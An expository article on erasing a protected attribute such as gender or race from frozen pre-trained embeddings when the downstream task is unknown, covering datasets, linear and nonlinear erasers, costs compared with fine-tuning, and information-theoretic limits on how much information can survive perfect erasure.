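# Erasing a concept from fixed pre-trained embeddings when the later task is unknown

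## What does it mean to erase a concept from an embedding?

An embedding is a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, that a trained model computes from an input such as a word, a document or a photograph. Similar inputs tend to get nearby vectors, so a small classifier trained on embeddings can sort reviews into good and bad or match résumés to jobs. The vectors also encode unintended attributes, such as the gender, race or religion of the person who wrote the text or whom it describes. Concept erasure changes the vectors to remove one such attribute while preserving as much of everything else as possible. In one common version of the task, the embeddings have already been computed, the model that produced them is left unchanged, and the person doing the erasing does not know what the embeddings will be used for.

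### One biography and its letters

*Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) gives an invented biography of Nancy Lee, a registered nurse who graduated from Lehigh University in 1998 and has years of experience in weight loss surgery, patient support and diabetes. The researchers remove the first sentence, which names her occupation, and train a classifier to predict "nurse" from the rest.

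A language model turns what is left of the text into the embedding X, a vector whose length depends on the model. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) got 768 numbers per text from BERT, an older language model that is still the usual test case, and 4,096 from a DeepSeek model with seven billion parameters. The concept C is the labelled attribute to remove, here gender. The target variable Y is whatever a later user wants to predict. One user may want to predict Nancy's profession, and another may want to predict from the same vector whether she has a degree or which branch of medicine she works in. An eraser is a function that takes X and returns a new vector Z, the erased embedding.

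A probe is a classifier trained on embeddings to test whether they reveal a variable. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, call an attribute "leaked" if a classifier can learn to predict it from the vectors better than chance, and "guarded" if none can. Leakage is how well probes predict C from Z. Utility is how much other information Z keeps, often measured by accuracy on a later task.

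Deleting explicit gender words from a text leaves other signs of gender in it. De-Arteaga and colleagues removed first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mr" and "Ms", then trained classifiers to predict gender from the remaining text, using a sample with equal numbers of men and women in each of 21 occupations. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time, but a classifier that used only which words occurred reached 65.5 percent and a neural network reached 68.2 percent. The network relied on words like "husband" and "mother", but so many ordinary words correlate slightly with gender that deleting them all was not feasible. The remaining signal matters for the people described. With names and pronouns still in the text, the simpler word-based occupation classifier correctly identified 71 percent of male surgeons but 54.5 percent of female surgeons. As a result, women were 14.6 percent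 of the surgeons in the test data but only 11.6 percent of those it identified correctly. Removing the explicit gender words reduced such gaps but did not eliminate them.

### Two aims, each trivial alone

An eraser should turn an embedding X into a new embedding Z that nobody can use to predict the concept C, while keeping as much of the other information in X as possible.

Erasing a concept means removing it from the embeddings while keeping their other information. Replacing every embedding with random numbers, or giving every input the same vector, removes the concept but also everything else. Leaving the embeddings unchanged keeps it all, including the concept. *Robust Concept Erasure via Kernelized Rate-Distortion Maximization* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Monath and colleagues, 2023) reports results for both extremes using BERT embeddings of tweets, with the author's race as the concept and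 the tweet's sentiment as the target. From the original embeddings, a probe predicted race correctly 87.7 percent of the time and sentiment 75.5 percent. From random vectors, it scored 50.5 and 50.8 percent, which is about chance, so the random vectors hid race about as well as possible but were useless for predicting sentiment.

A low leakage figure means little without knowing how much other information the erasure removed. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) combines both aims in the principle that erasure should remove the concept and nothing else.

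### Covariance and independence

Covariance measures whether two quantities rise and fall together along a straight line. Its formula is

Cov(x, C) = E[xC] − E[x]·E[C],

where E stands for the average. Let x be a single coordinate of the embedding, and code gender as C = 1 for women and C = 0 for men. Suppose two women have x = 3 and x = 1, and two men have x = 1 and x = −1. The average of xC is (3 + 1 + 0 + 0)/4 = 1. The average of x is also 1 and the average of C is 0.5, so the covariance is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. With a two-valued concept, this number is zero exactly when the two groups have the same average x. Here they do not: the women average 2 and the men 0.

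A real embedding has hundreds of coordinates, and zero covariance means that every one of them has zero covariance with the concept label. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) applies this condition to image embeddings. Its eraser multiplies each embedding by a matrix and adds a shift, both chosen to move the embeddings as little as possible while giving them zero covariance with a present-or-absent label on the training data.

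Independence is a stronger condition than zero covariance. Two variables are independent when knowing the value of one doesn't change the probabilities for the other. Suppose the two women have x = −2 and x = 2, and the two men have x = −1 and x = 1. Both groups average zero, so the covariance is zero, and the best-fitting straight line for predicting C from x is flat, giving 0.5 for everyone. But x² is 4 for both women and 1 for both men, so a nonlinear probe, even a small neural network, can identify gender here without error.

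Linear guardedness means that no linear predictor of the concept C from the embedding Z achieves a lower average loss than a constant guess. This is equivalent to zero covariance between Z and C. Full independence means that Z contains no information about C that any kind of predictor could use.

### Entropy and mutual information

Covariance misses the squared pattern, so a measure of complete erasure has to come from elsewhere, and the usual choice is information theory. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits:

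H(C) = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c),

summed over the possible values of C. If half of the people are women, gender has an entropy of 1 bit, the content of one fair yes-or-no question. If nine in ten are women, it drops to 0.47 bits, because one could guess well without asking. A choice among 28 equally common professions carries log₂ 28, or about 4.8 bits, and less if some professions are far more common than others.

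Mutual information is the amount by which uncertainty about one variable falls once the other is known:

I(Z; C) = H(C) − H(C | Z).

Say half of the people are women and the erased embedding Z takes only two values, a and b. Ninety percent of the people at a are women, and 90 percent of those at b are men. Uncertainty about gender is 1 bit before seeing Z and 0.47 bits afterwards, so the mutual information between Z and gender is 0.53 bits. The best possible probe predicts gender correctly 90 percent of the time. In the example with the squares, the mutual information between x and C is the full 1 bit even though the covariance is zero. Mutual information is zero exactly when two variables are independent.

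To meet both aims, we want the eraser that makes I(Z; X) as large as possible while keeping I(Z; C) = 0. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) uses a slightly looser objective that allows I(Z; C) to be a small number, and calls erasure "perfect" only when I(Z; C) is zero.

If there are four equally common kinds of biography (female nurse, male nurse, female surgeon, male surgeon) and an embedding records only which kind a biography is, the embedding has an entropy of 2 bits.

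| Eraser | What Z reveals about gender, I(Z; C) | What Z keeps of X, I(Z; X) |
|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| Same vector for everybody | 0 | 0 |
| Random vector unrelated to X | 0 | 0 |
| Record only nurse or surgeon | 0 | 1 bit |

The last eraser is the most desirable. It keeps the concept-independent part of the embedding, written U. This is a variable that is independent of C and that, together with C, determines X. In the toy population, U is profession, but real professions are not independent of gender. Where 14.6 percent of surgeons are women, learning that somebody is a surgeon shifts the odds on gender, so an eraser cannot keep profession whole and hide gender completely.

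### Erasing without a task

Profession was an arbitrary choice of task in the toy example. Much of the older work on fair or invariant representations starts by choosing a task and builds everything around it. In the standard method, as Elazar and Goldberg describe it, an encoder turns the text into a vector, a classifier predicts Y from the vector, and a second classifier, the adversary, tries to predict C from it. The encoder is trained to lower the first classifier's error and raise the adversary's. If this succeeds, the vector predicts Y well and C poorly.

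That recipe does not reward the encoder for keeping information that doesn't help with Y. An encoder trained on profession may discard the city where Nancy works or the tone in which she writes. This is fine for an employer with one fixed task, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to pass the vectors on to others. In slides on their method, Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues describe this situation, in which a data distributor sends text embeddings through an interface to several users, does not know what they will do with them, and wants to remove nationality first.

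Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues give two differences between concept erasure and the adversarial recipe. In concept erasure, the original embeddings stay frozen, often because retraining costs too much or the model's owner doesn't allow access to it, and no particular later task guides the erasure. However, an eraser for frozen embeddings can still use task labels. Akbari and colleagues run theirs both with and without them, and call the two set-ups supervised and unsupervised. Both set-ups need labels for the concept, so task-aware and task-blind are clearer names. A task-blind eraser is fitted on pairs of X and C, and Y is used only afterwards, to evaluate the result.

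### Where the idea and the name come from

This line of work goes back to *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016). The paper studied word embeddings, which give each word one vector regardless of context. Its vectors came from word2vec, a program that had learned 300 numbers for each of three million words and phrases from Google News articles. Such vectors were famous for their arithmetic. "Man" minus "woman" is close to both "king" minus "queen" and "computer programmer" minus "homemaker".

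Bolukbasi and colleagues found that a small number of directions in the space captured much of this. They removed the gender component from words that are gender-neutral by definition, such as "nurse", but kept it in words such as "brother" and "queen", where gender is part of the meaning. Their stated goals of reducing bias and keeping the embedding useful are the two aims above. They also noted that fairness research at the time assumed a system was classifying people, whereas word embeddings have "no a priori defined classification problem". They credit Schmidt, who had found the bias independently, with the simpler proposal of removing gender from the embedding entirely, and later erasure methods are closer to that proposal.

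The name "concept erasure" came later. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* traces it to papers by Ravfogel and colleagues from 2020 and 2022, which broadened the problem from gender in word vectors to any labelled variable in any set of representations.

In research on generative models, "concept erasure" has a different meaning. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) defines it as changing a generative model's parameters so that it stops producing certain content but still produces the rest. In *Localizing Concepts in Visual Autoregressive Models* (2026), the aim is an image generator that can no longer draw, say, Batman, with "a character" as the harmless substitute. That work includes a method that acts only during generation, but removing a concept permanently requires updating the weights. Deleting knowledge from a language model's weights, often called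 unlearning, belongs to the same family. All these methods are judged by what the model outputs, whereas erasure from an embedding is judged by what someone else can work out from the vector, and the model itself may stay unchanged.

### The usual test sets

Three collections of data recur in this research.

De-Arteaga and colleagues built Bias in Bios for the study above. They searched sixteen crawls of the public web, from 2014 to 2018, for lines that open with a name followed by "is a" and an occupation, and found 397,340 English biographies in 28 occupations. Gender is inferred from the pronouns, so it is binary and only probably matches how the person describes themselves. The occupations are very uneven, with 118,400 professors and 1,406 rappers. In the version that Simai and colleagues use, 53.7 percent of the people are men and about 30 percent are professors. Those two figures are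 the baselines for any probe, since always answering "man" or always answering "professor" reaches them without using the embedding.

The DIAL sets consist of tweets, with race as the concept. Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016) gathered 59.2 million tweets from 2.8 million users in the United States for *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*. They matched each tweet's coordinates to a census area of typically 600 to 3,000 residents, averaged the demographics of those areas for each user, and fitted a statistical model that combined these averages with the words of each tweet. Elazar and Goldberg kept the tweets that the model classified with more than 80 percent confidence and derived two tasks from them. For the sentiment task, they sorted tweets by happy or sad emojis and then deleted the emojis. For the mention task, they recorded whether a tweet addressed another user and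 then deleted that user's name.

The race labels in DIAL distinguish tweets in African-American English from tweets in Standard American English. Blodgett and colleagues warn that not all African-Americans speak African-American English, and that some of its speakers are not African-American. The labels also depend partly on wording, so they are unusually easy to predict from the text, which is why Elazar and Goldberg call the data an extreme case. The share of each class varies between versions of the dataset. Elazar and Goldberg balanced theirs, so a blind guess at race is right half the time. In the sentiment set of Simai and colleagues, 63 percent of the tweets are in Standard American English, so a probe could reach 63 percent accuracy by always predicting that class. Leakage figures from the two versions are therefore not directly comparable.

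*Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2014) introduced CelebA, a dataset of face images, as part of a database with more than eight million attribute labels. *A Jointly Learned Deep Architecture for Facial Attribute Analysis and Face Detection* (2017) describes CelebA as having roughly 200,000 images of 10,000 people, with 40 yes-or-no attributes per image. The dataset doesn't designate a concept to erase, so researchers choose one attribute as the concept and another as the target. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues erased whether a person wears makeup and used the annotators' judgments of attractiveness as the target. Erasure lowered the accuracy of predicting makeup from 85.7 to 69.6 percent. With this many labels, a tester could also check dozens of possible targets after a single erasure, which the biographies and tweets don't allow.

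## Why change the embeddings instead of retraining the model?

The most direct way to keep embeddings from revealing gender would be to retrain the model that produces them. Akbari and colleagues call this fine-tuned erasure. It changes the model's parameters, so it requires access to the model. Post-hoc erasure changes only the embeddings, and it is often the only option for people who cannot afford to retrain the model or do not control it.

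### The computing bill

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on new data. The usual training algorithm keeps four numbers in memory for every parameter: the parameter itself, its gradient (which gives the direction of the next adjustment) and two running averages. At four bytes per number, a model with seven billion parameters, like the DeepSeek model that Akbari and colleagues tested, needs 112 gigabytes of memory before it processes any text. Some variants need less memory because they update only a small share of the parameters, but they still have to run the whole model on every training example.

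A linear eraser needs only the finished embeddings. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimates that fitting one takes about nd² + d³ operations for n embeddings of d numbers each. The nd² term is for computing the covariance matrix, which has an entry for every pair of coordinates, each averaged over all n embeddings. The d³ term is for computing the square root and inverse of that matrix. For a million embeddings of 3,072 numbers, the total is about 9.5 trillion operations, which an ordinary desktop computer can do in minutes.

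Applying the eraser costs even less. Multiplying an embedding by a full matrix would take d² multiplications, but an eraser for a two-valued concept can remove a single direction. The data holder can store it as two vectors, u and v, together with the average embedding μ, and compute

Z = X − u · vᵀ(X − μ).

Here the number vᵀ(X − μ) is the amount to remove along the direction u. Removing it takes about 2d multiplications per embedding, or 6,144 instead of 9.4 million when d is 3,072. Nonlinear erasers need more compute because fitting them means training a neural network, but that network also takes finished embeddings as input, so the large model never has to run again.

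### What embedding services let customers change

Many embeddings come from commercial services that return a vector and some metadata for each text but don't give customers the model's parameters or gradients. According to OpenAI's *Vector embeddings*, customers can choose between two current models, which return 1,536 and 3,072 numbers by default, and can ask for a shorter vector. According to Google's *Embeddings*, customers using Gemini Embedding 2 can set the vector's length between 128 and 3,072 numbers and put an instruction such as "task: clustering" in front of the text.

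None of these options removes a chosen attribute. The instruction specifies a broad kind of use, not a variable to keep or hide. Shortening drops numbers from the end of the vector, but both companies trained their models so that the remaining numbers still carry the meaning. On MTEB, a common benchmark for embeddings, Google's previous model scores 68.17 with 1,536 numbers and 63.31 with 128. There is no reason to expect a shortened vector to hide gender.

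Customers can fine-tune some hosted models, but fine-tuning is poorly suited to erasing a concept. Google Cloud's *Tune text embeddings* lists three older text models that customers can tune, and no Gemini embedding model. Customers upload documents, search queries and scores for how relevant each document is to each query. They can adjust settings such as the number of training steps and the learning rate, but cannot add a penalty for vectors that reveal gender. Tuning requires graphics processors, and customers must then manage the hardware that runs the tuned model.

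OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service and notified developers on May 7, 2026. Existing active customers can train models until January 6, 2027, after which nobody can start a new training job, according to the notice quoted in a post on the company's developer forum, *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*. The service seems to have been little use for embeddings. A user in another forum thread, *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, mentions only variants of GPT-4.1 and o4-mini as open to fine-tuning, and these models generate text.

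Anyone can download and retrain an open model such as BERT, but the computing can be expensive, and retraining doesn't change embeddings that already exist.

### Embeddings already stored or shared

Retraining a model does not change the vectors it has already produced, and vectors from the retrained model may not be comparable with the old ones. For example, Google warns that its two Gemini embedding models produce incompatible vectors, so a customer who switches between them must embed all existing data again.

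Embedding the texts again can be inexpensive. OpenAI charges $0.13 per million tokens (the word fragments into which a model splits text) for *text-embedding-3-large*. At 800 tokens a page, ten million pages would cost about $1,040. The job would take about 13 hours at the highest rate limit, ten million tokens a minute, or five and a half days at one million. But the holder of the embeddings must still have the original texts, and must then rebuild any search index or classifier that depends on the old vectors. An eraser needs only the vectors, although classifiers trained on the old ones may need refitting too.

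Someone who receives embeddings without the raw data cannot recompute them. He et al. describe sharing embeddings in place of images for medical research across several hospitals. Embeddings take less space to store and send than the images, and recipients can train small models on them without running the large one. One group has published embeddings of chest radiographs, and others use frozen embeddings for federated learning, in which institutions train a shared model without pooling their data. Text embeddings are also shared, and OpenAI tells its customers that they own their embeddings and may share them online. Sharing embeddings instead of records does not by itself protect privacy, since earlier studies have inferred sensitive attributes from medical embeddings. The original holder cannot erase anything from a copy that another institution already has, so the holder should erase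 the concept before releasing the embeddings.

### Why there is often no target to preserve

If the data holder knew what later users wanted to predict, the eraser could preserve the information needed to predict it, but often the holder cannot know. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues give the example of student essays, where the concept to erase might be the student's country, income or political affiliation. One recipient might want to grade the essays, another might want to detect copying, and a third might have a use nobody has thought of yet.

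Even a single holder can use the same vectors for many tasks. OpenAI demonstrates its service on 1,000 Amazon food reviews, which it embeds once and saves to a file. A model trained on such vectors predicts a reviewer's star rating to within 0.39 stars on average. A clustering algorithm sorts the reviews, without labels, into four groups: one about dog food, one of negative reviews and two of positive ones. Nobody had labelled dog food as a target, so an eraser fitted to preserve star ratings could have removed the information that distinguishes that group.

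Search has no target variable either. A search engine ranks documents by how close their vectors are to the query's vector, so erasure has to preserve the pattern of distances between vectors, including distances to queries that people have not written yet. Labels for Y would not describe that pattern even if the holder had them.

### Who knows what

He and colleagues study a data holder who shares embeddings for one approved task, and they distinguish three parties that also appear when the task is unknown. The data holder has the raw data, the embeddings X, and concept labels C for at least a sample of the data. The later user receives the erased embeddings Z and brings labels for Y. The attacker also has Z and wants to predict C.

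He and colleagues assume that the attacker already knows C for some of the people in the release. For example, a hospital that takes part in a joint study has the records of its own patients. It could train a classifier on their erased embeddings and apply it to the patients of other hospitals. It doesn't need a copy of the eraser, and the classifier can be nonlinear. The hospital may also know Y, because the holder released it or because the hospital is itself a later user, and knowing Y can make C easier to predict.

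Erasure protects only the edited embeddings, Z. It does not help against someone who obtains the original embeddings, X, or who has the original text and can run it through the same public model. The holder therefore has to withhold both X and the text.

### What the eraser needs to see

Every eraser needs concept labels for fitting, but erasers differ in what they need to process a new embedding. *LEACE* (2023), the standard linear eraser, learns one map from a labelled sample and then needs only the new embedding. The same is true of the nonlinear erasers KRaM (Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues) and Obliviator (Akbari and colleagues), which learn their maps with neural networks.

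A variant called Oracle LEACE also needs the concept label of every embedding it changes. Its formula is

Z = X − Σ_XC Σ_CC⁺ (C − E[C]),

where Σ_XC holds the covariances between the embedding and the concept, and Σ_CC is the variance of the concept. The superscript plus marks a pseudoinverse, which for a single two-valued label just means dividing by the variance. The formula predicts each embedding from its concept label by linear regression, subtracts the prediction, and adds a constant so that the overall average stays the same.

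Using the gender label lets a linear eraser preserve more information, as the four people from the covariance example show. The women had x = 3 and x = 1, and the men had x = 1 and x = −1. The covariance was 0.5 and the variance of C is 0.25, so the ratio is 2. Since C − E[C] is 0.5 for women and −0.5 for men, the formula subtracts 1 from each woman's value and adds 1 to each man's. Both groups end up with the values 2 and 0, so x no longer reveals gender, but the difference within each group is unchanged. A linear eraser that uses only x must apply the same map ax + b to everyone. The two groups then have equal averages only if a = 0, which gives all four people the same value. The loss is less drastic in a real embedding, where such an eraser removes one direction out of hundreds.

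Oracle LEACE needs a concept label for every embedding it edits. A job applicant would have to state their gender so that the software could remove it, and a search query has no gender label. The method therefore suits a finished dataset in which every entry is labeled. Post-hoc orthogonalization, which other researchers have proposed for chest radiograph embeddings, also subtracts a regression on the protected attributes, so it has the same limitation. He and colleagues propose TC-LEACE for the case where the task is known. Fitting it requires labels for both C and Y, but applying it requires neither.

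| Eraser | Labels needed to fit it | Needed for each new embedding |
|---|---|---|
| LEACE | C | X |
| KRaM, Obliviator | C, with Y optional | X |
| Oracle LEACE, orthogonalization | C | X and C |
| TC-LEACE | C and Y | X |

### What post-hoc erasure gives up

In a frozen model, training has already fixed how the embeddings represent each attribute. If the directions that encode gender overlap with those that encode smiling, removing gender also removes some of the information about smiling. A model that is still training can learn to store the two separately.

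*Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure* (Eid, Slim and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches. Its system, LEAPSC, turns a small photograph into 128 numbers and sends them over a noisy channel to a receiver, which predicts Y from them. On CelebA, Y was whether the person was smiling and C was gender. On FairFace, another set of face images, Y was gender and C was race, in seven classes.

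LEAPSC first trains the encoder on the task alone for 18 passes through the data, then spends six passes training classifiers to act as attackers. In the last 28 passes, it applies a linear eraser to the encoder's output and trains the encoder to predict Y from what is left. This rewards the encoder for moving information about smiling into directions that survive the erasure. The system refits the eraser every five passes because a changing encoder could otherwise move information about gender into a direction that the old eraser does not remove, a problem that a frozen model does not have.

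Erasing the concept during training, as LEAPSC does, gave much higher task accuracy than post-hoc erasure with the same type of encoder. Accuracy was 0.863 against 0.607 on CelebA, and 0.756 against 0.527 on FairFace. Leakage was similar. On CelebA, a neural network predicted gender with an accuracy of about 0.55 from the LEAPSC vectors and 0.56 from the post-hoc vectors. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on the LEAPSC vectors (0.538 against 0.502).

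The gap arises because LEAPSC has two advantages over a task-blind eraser. It can change the encoder, and it uses task labels to do so. It even fits separate erasers for smiling and non-smiling faces, and when used, it first predicts Y to choose between them. A data holder who could retrain the model but did not know the task would have only the first advantage, and the experiment does not measure how much that alone would help.

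There was also little gender information to remove. A comparable system with no privacy mechanism had a task accuracy of 0.851, and a neural network predicted gender from its vectors with an accuracy of 0.569, lower than the 0.580 achieved by guessing gender from the smile label alone. When Eid and colleagues switched off every privacy term in LEAPSC, leakage stayed at 0.553, the same as for the full system. So the comparison is stronger evidence that post-hoc erasure can reduce task accuracy than that erasure during training protects privacy. Even the reduction in accuracy is hard to interpret, since Eid and colleagues do not state whether they retrained the smile classifier on the post-hoc erased vectors. A classifier trained on the unerased vectors could fail on the erased ones even if they still contained the information about smiling.

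Post-hoc erasure did far less damage to other attributes when He and colleagues applied LEACE to CelebA embeddings from four general-purpose image models. They tested 85 pairs of attributes, retrained the probes after erasure, and measured how often a probe for the kept attribute ranked a random positive example above a random negative one. For linear probes, this rate fell by less than 0.02 on average. These embeddings have 768 numbers and come from broadly trained models, so they may have more room for separate attributes than a 128-number embedding trained to detect a smile. However, neural networks could still recover most of the erased attributes.

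Retraining does not guarantee erasure either. Akbari and colleagues tested two methods that fine-tune the language model, AdS and FaRM, and could still partly recover the concept with a suitable classifier. Both methods use task labels when they fine-tune. FaRM also has a post hoc version, which changes the embeddings and leaves the model as it is. In Akbari and colleagues' overview of six families of erasers, every family that can run without task labels, including FaRM, does so post hoc.

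## How much of an embedding can survive if the concept is removed completely?

Post-hoc erasure badly damaged the CelebA embeddings in one experiment and hardly affected them in another, so it helps to know how much damage is unavoidable. By information theory, an erased embedding Z that contains no information about the concept C can keep at most H(X | C) bits of information about the original embedding X. H(X | C) is the average uncertainty about X that remains once C is known.

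### Where the limit comes from

The derivation needs two conditions. First, the eraser's only input is X, so Z depends on C only through X and adds no information about C once X is known. This means I(Z; C | X) = 0, where the vertical bar means that the mutual information is computed for each fixed value of X and then averaged. Second, erasure is perfect, so I(Z; C) = 0.

The chain rule of information theory gives two ways to break down what Z reveals about X and C together:

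I(Z; X) + I(Z; C | X) = I(Z; C) + I(Z; X | C).

The conditions remove one term from each side, which leaves

I(Z; X) = I(Z; X | C) = H(X | C) − H(X | Z, C) ≤ H(X | C).

After perfect erasure, Z carries information only about differences between embeddings within the same concept group. Z reaches the limit when Z and C together determine X, because H(X | Z, C) is then zero. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* proves the bound this way. Since H(X | C) = H(X) − I(X; C), perfect erasure loses at least as many bits as X contains about C.

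A two-valued concept carries at most 1 bit, which is very little of the information in a realistic dataset. If each of the 397,340 biographies in Bias in Bios is equally likely and has its own distinct embedding, the entropy of the embeddings, H(X), is log₂ 397,340, or about 18.6 bits. Gender accounts for about 1 bit, so about 17.6 bits could survive. But those bits measure only how well the erased embedding Z tells individual biographies apart. An eraser that gave every biography an arbitrary serial number could score well on this measure, even though nobody could train a useful classifier on serial numbers.

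### Partial erasure

Some users may accept a little leakage in return for more information. Let ε(u) be the smallest leakage I(Z; C) that any eraser can achieve while keeping at least u bits about X. Calmon, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2017), in *Principal Inertia Components and Applications*, call this the privacy funnel function and prove that

max{0, u − H(X | C)} ≤ ε(u) ≤ u · I(X; C) / H(X).

The lower bound follows from the same chain rule. When erasure is imperfect, I(Z; C) = I(Z; X) − I(Z; X | C), and the last term is at most H(X | C). Each bit of information about X kept beyond H(X | C) therefore leaks at least one bit about the concept.

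A crude eraser can reach the upper bound by releasing X unchanged with probability u/H(X) and releasing a blank otherwise. It keeps u bits on average and leaks a fraction u/H(X) of I(X; C).

In the earlier example of four equally common kinds of biography, H(X) is 2 bits and H(X | C) is 1 bit. An eraser that keeps 1.5 bits must leak at least 0.5 bits about gender, and the crude eraser leaks 0.75. A better eraser always releases the profession and adds the gender half of the time, which leaks exactly 0.5 bits. Calmon and colleagues show that this method reaches the minimum whenever X consists of C and a separate variable independent of C. If C instead determines X completely, all information about X is also information about C, so perfect erasure leaves nothing.

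### Groups with matching probabilities

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* uses a four-point example with the same structure as the four kinds of biography. It has two equally likely groups, each split evenly between two embeddings that the other group does not share.

| Embedding | Kind of biography | Probability within its group | Erased embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | male nurse | 0.5 | a |
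| x₂ | male surgeon | 0.5 | b |
| x₃ | female nurse | 0.5 | a |
| x₄ | female surgeon | 0.5 | b |

This eraser records only whether the profession is nurse or surgeon, so it keeps 1 of the 2 bits and hides gender. Anyone who knows the gender and sees a or b can recover the original embedding, so 1 bit is the limit.

The paper calls erasers of this type perfect erasure functions. They work for any number of groups, as long as the embedding probabilities within each group are the same up to reordering. The eraser matches each embedding in one group with an equally probable embedding in every other group and gives all the matched embeddings the same output. If several embeddings in a group are equally probable, any of them can be used for the match.

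### Groups with different probabilities

Now suppose that 90 percent of the women are nurses and 10 percent are surgeons, while the men are still split evenly. The limit falls to

H(X | C) = ½ · 1 + ½ · 0.47 ≈ 0.73 bits.

A deterministic eraser, which always gives the same output for the same input, can no longer keep anything. Every output has to be equally common among men and women. The share of men who get a given output can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, and the share of women can only be 0, 0.1, 0.9 or 1. The only values in common are 0 and 1, so everybody must get the same output.

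A random map can split a group. Suppose the eraser again has outputs a and b and must use each half of the time for both genders. It can send male nurses to a and male surgeons to b, as before. For the women it needs a coupling, which is a table of joint probabilities with prescribed row and column totals:

| | Output a (total 0.5) | Output b (total 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Female nurse (total 0.9) | 0.5 | 0.4 |
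| Female surgeon (total 0.1) | 0 | 0.1 |

The eraser sends each female nurse to a with probability 5/9 and to b with probability 4/9, and it sends every female surgeon to b. Many other tables have the same totals. For example, the eraser could choose the output by a fair coin toss for every woman, but Z would then reveal nothing about a woman's profession. The most informative table is the one with the lowest entropy, called the minimum-entropy coupling, because

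I(X; Z) = H(X) + H(Z) − H(X, Z)

within each group, and the totals fix the first two terms. The table above has an entropy of 1.36 bits and keeps 0.11 bits about the women's professions. The men keep their full bit, so the average is about 0.55 bits.

Finding a minimum-entropy coupling is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. A fast greedy algorithm comes within 0.53 bits for two distributions. The eraser must also choose the common output distribution, Q. The information it keeps is

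I(Z; X) = H(X | C) + H(Q) − Σ p(c) H_min(P_c, Q),

where P_c is the distribution of embeddings in group c and H_min is the entropy of the best coupling. The paper tries each group's own distribution as Q, along with one found by Bayesian optimization, a search method for functions that are expensive to evaluate. Here the men's distribution gives 0.55 bits and the women's gives 0.29.

According to *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure*, groups with unequal probabilities cannot reach the limit. That is true of deterministic maps but not of random ones. In this example, three outputs are enough:

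| | z₁ | z₂ | z₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male nurse | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Male surgeon | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Female nurse | 5/9 | 4/9 | 0 |
| Female surgeon | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each row gives the eraser's probability of picking each output. Both genders get the three outputs with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, so Z is independent of gender. Gender and output together determine profession, so Z keeps the full 0.73 bits. The formula above gives the same answer with this Q, so the shortfall came from the choice of Q.

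*Structure and Complexity of Perfect Functional Representations* (Coban, Shkel and Telatar, 2026) studies when a random map can reach the limit exactly. It always can if no embedding occurs in more than one group. For two groups, the proof contains a simple recipe that outputs a pair of embeddings. Given a man's embedding, the eraser puts it first and adds a random woman's embedding. Given a woman's embedding, it puts hers second, after a random man's. The output is always a random man's embedding followed by a random woman's, so it doesn't reveal the gender of the input. The recipe reaches the limit, and someone who knows the gender can read X from the correct half. However, a user who doesn't know the gender can't tell which half to use.

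### Embeddings that occur in more than one group

If the same embedding can come from a man or a woman, even a random map may not reach the limit. *On Perfect Privacy and Maximal Correlation* (Rassouli and Gündüz, 2017) shows how to find the best perfect eraser for finite data by linear programming, which optimizes a weighted sum under linear constraints. The people who receive a given output must have the same mix of concept values as the whole population. The method lists the simplest blends of embeddings with this property and chooses how often to use each.

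In Rassouli and Gündüz's example, four embeddings have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, and the first concept value has a 46.25 percent share of the population. Its share is 30 percent at the first embedding and 80 percent at the second. An output that comes from the first embedding 67.5 percent of the time and from the second 32.5 percent of the time matches the population share, since 0.675 × 0.30 + 0.325 × 0.80 = 0.4625. The best eraser uses this blend and two others, and keeps about 0.9 bits. The upper limit, H(X | C), is 1.62 bits when calculated from the same probabilities, though Rassouli and Gündüz report 1.31. An eraser can always keep something if there are more distinct embeddings than concept values, because the weights it can adjust then outnumber the constraints it must meet.

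An eraser that also sees the concept label, as Oracle LEACE does, can keep more. Coban and colleagues prove that for a two-valued concept, the most it can keep is H(X) − r · H(C), where r is the total variation distance between the two groups. This distance is the largest difference between the groups in the probability that an embedding falls in any given set. In the example, r is about 0.36, so the maximum is 1.39 bits. The maximum equals H(X | C) if and only if every embedding that occurs in both groups is equally likely in both. With three or more groups, this condition is necessary but not sufficient, and deciding whether H(X | C) is reachable is NP-complete.

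Rassouli and Gündüz prove that if X and C are two correlated numbers with a joint Gaussian distribution, an eraser that uses only X can keep nothing. Oracle LEACE, which also uses C, can keep something, because what it leaves of Gaussian data is independent of C. The impossibility result is for a single number X, and in a vector with many coordinates, an eraser may be able to drop one direction and keep the rest.

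In another of their examples, the amount of information that can survive has no upper limit. X is spread evenly between 0 and 1 in one group and between 0 and 2 in the other. The eraser cuts each unit interval into M equal pieces, numbers them in the same order, and reports only the piece's number, Z. Both groups get every number equally often, so Z is independent of the group. It keeps log₂ M bits, and M can be arbitrarily large. For a real-valued embedding, a limit in bits therefore makes sense only if the embedding has fixed precision or comes from a finite list of possible vectors.

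### Testing perfect erasure functions

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* assumes that there are finitely many possible embeddings, that no embedding belongs to more than one group, and that the probabilities of the embeddings in each group are known. The paper defends the first assumption with the example of word embeddings, since English has a finite number of words.

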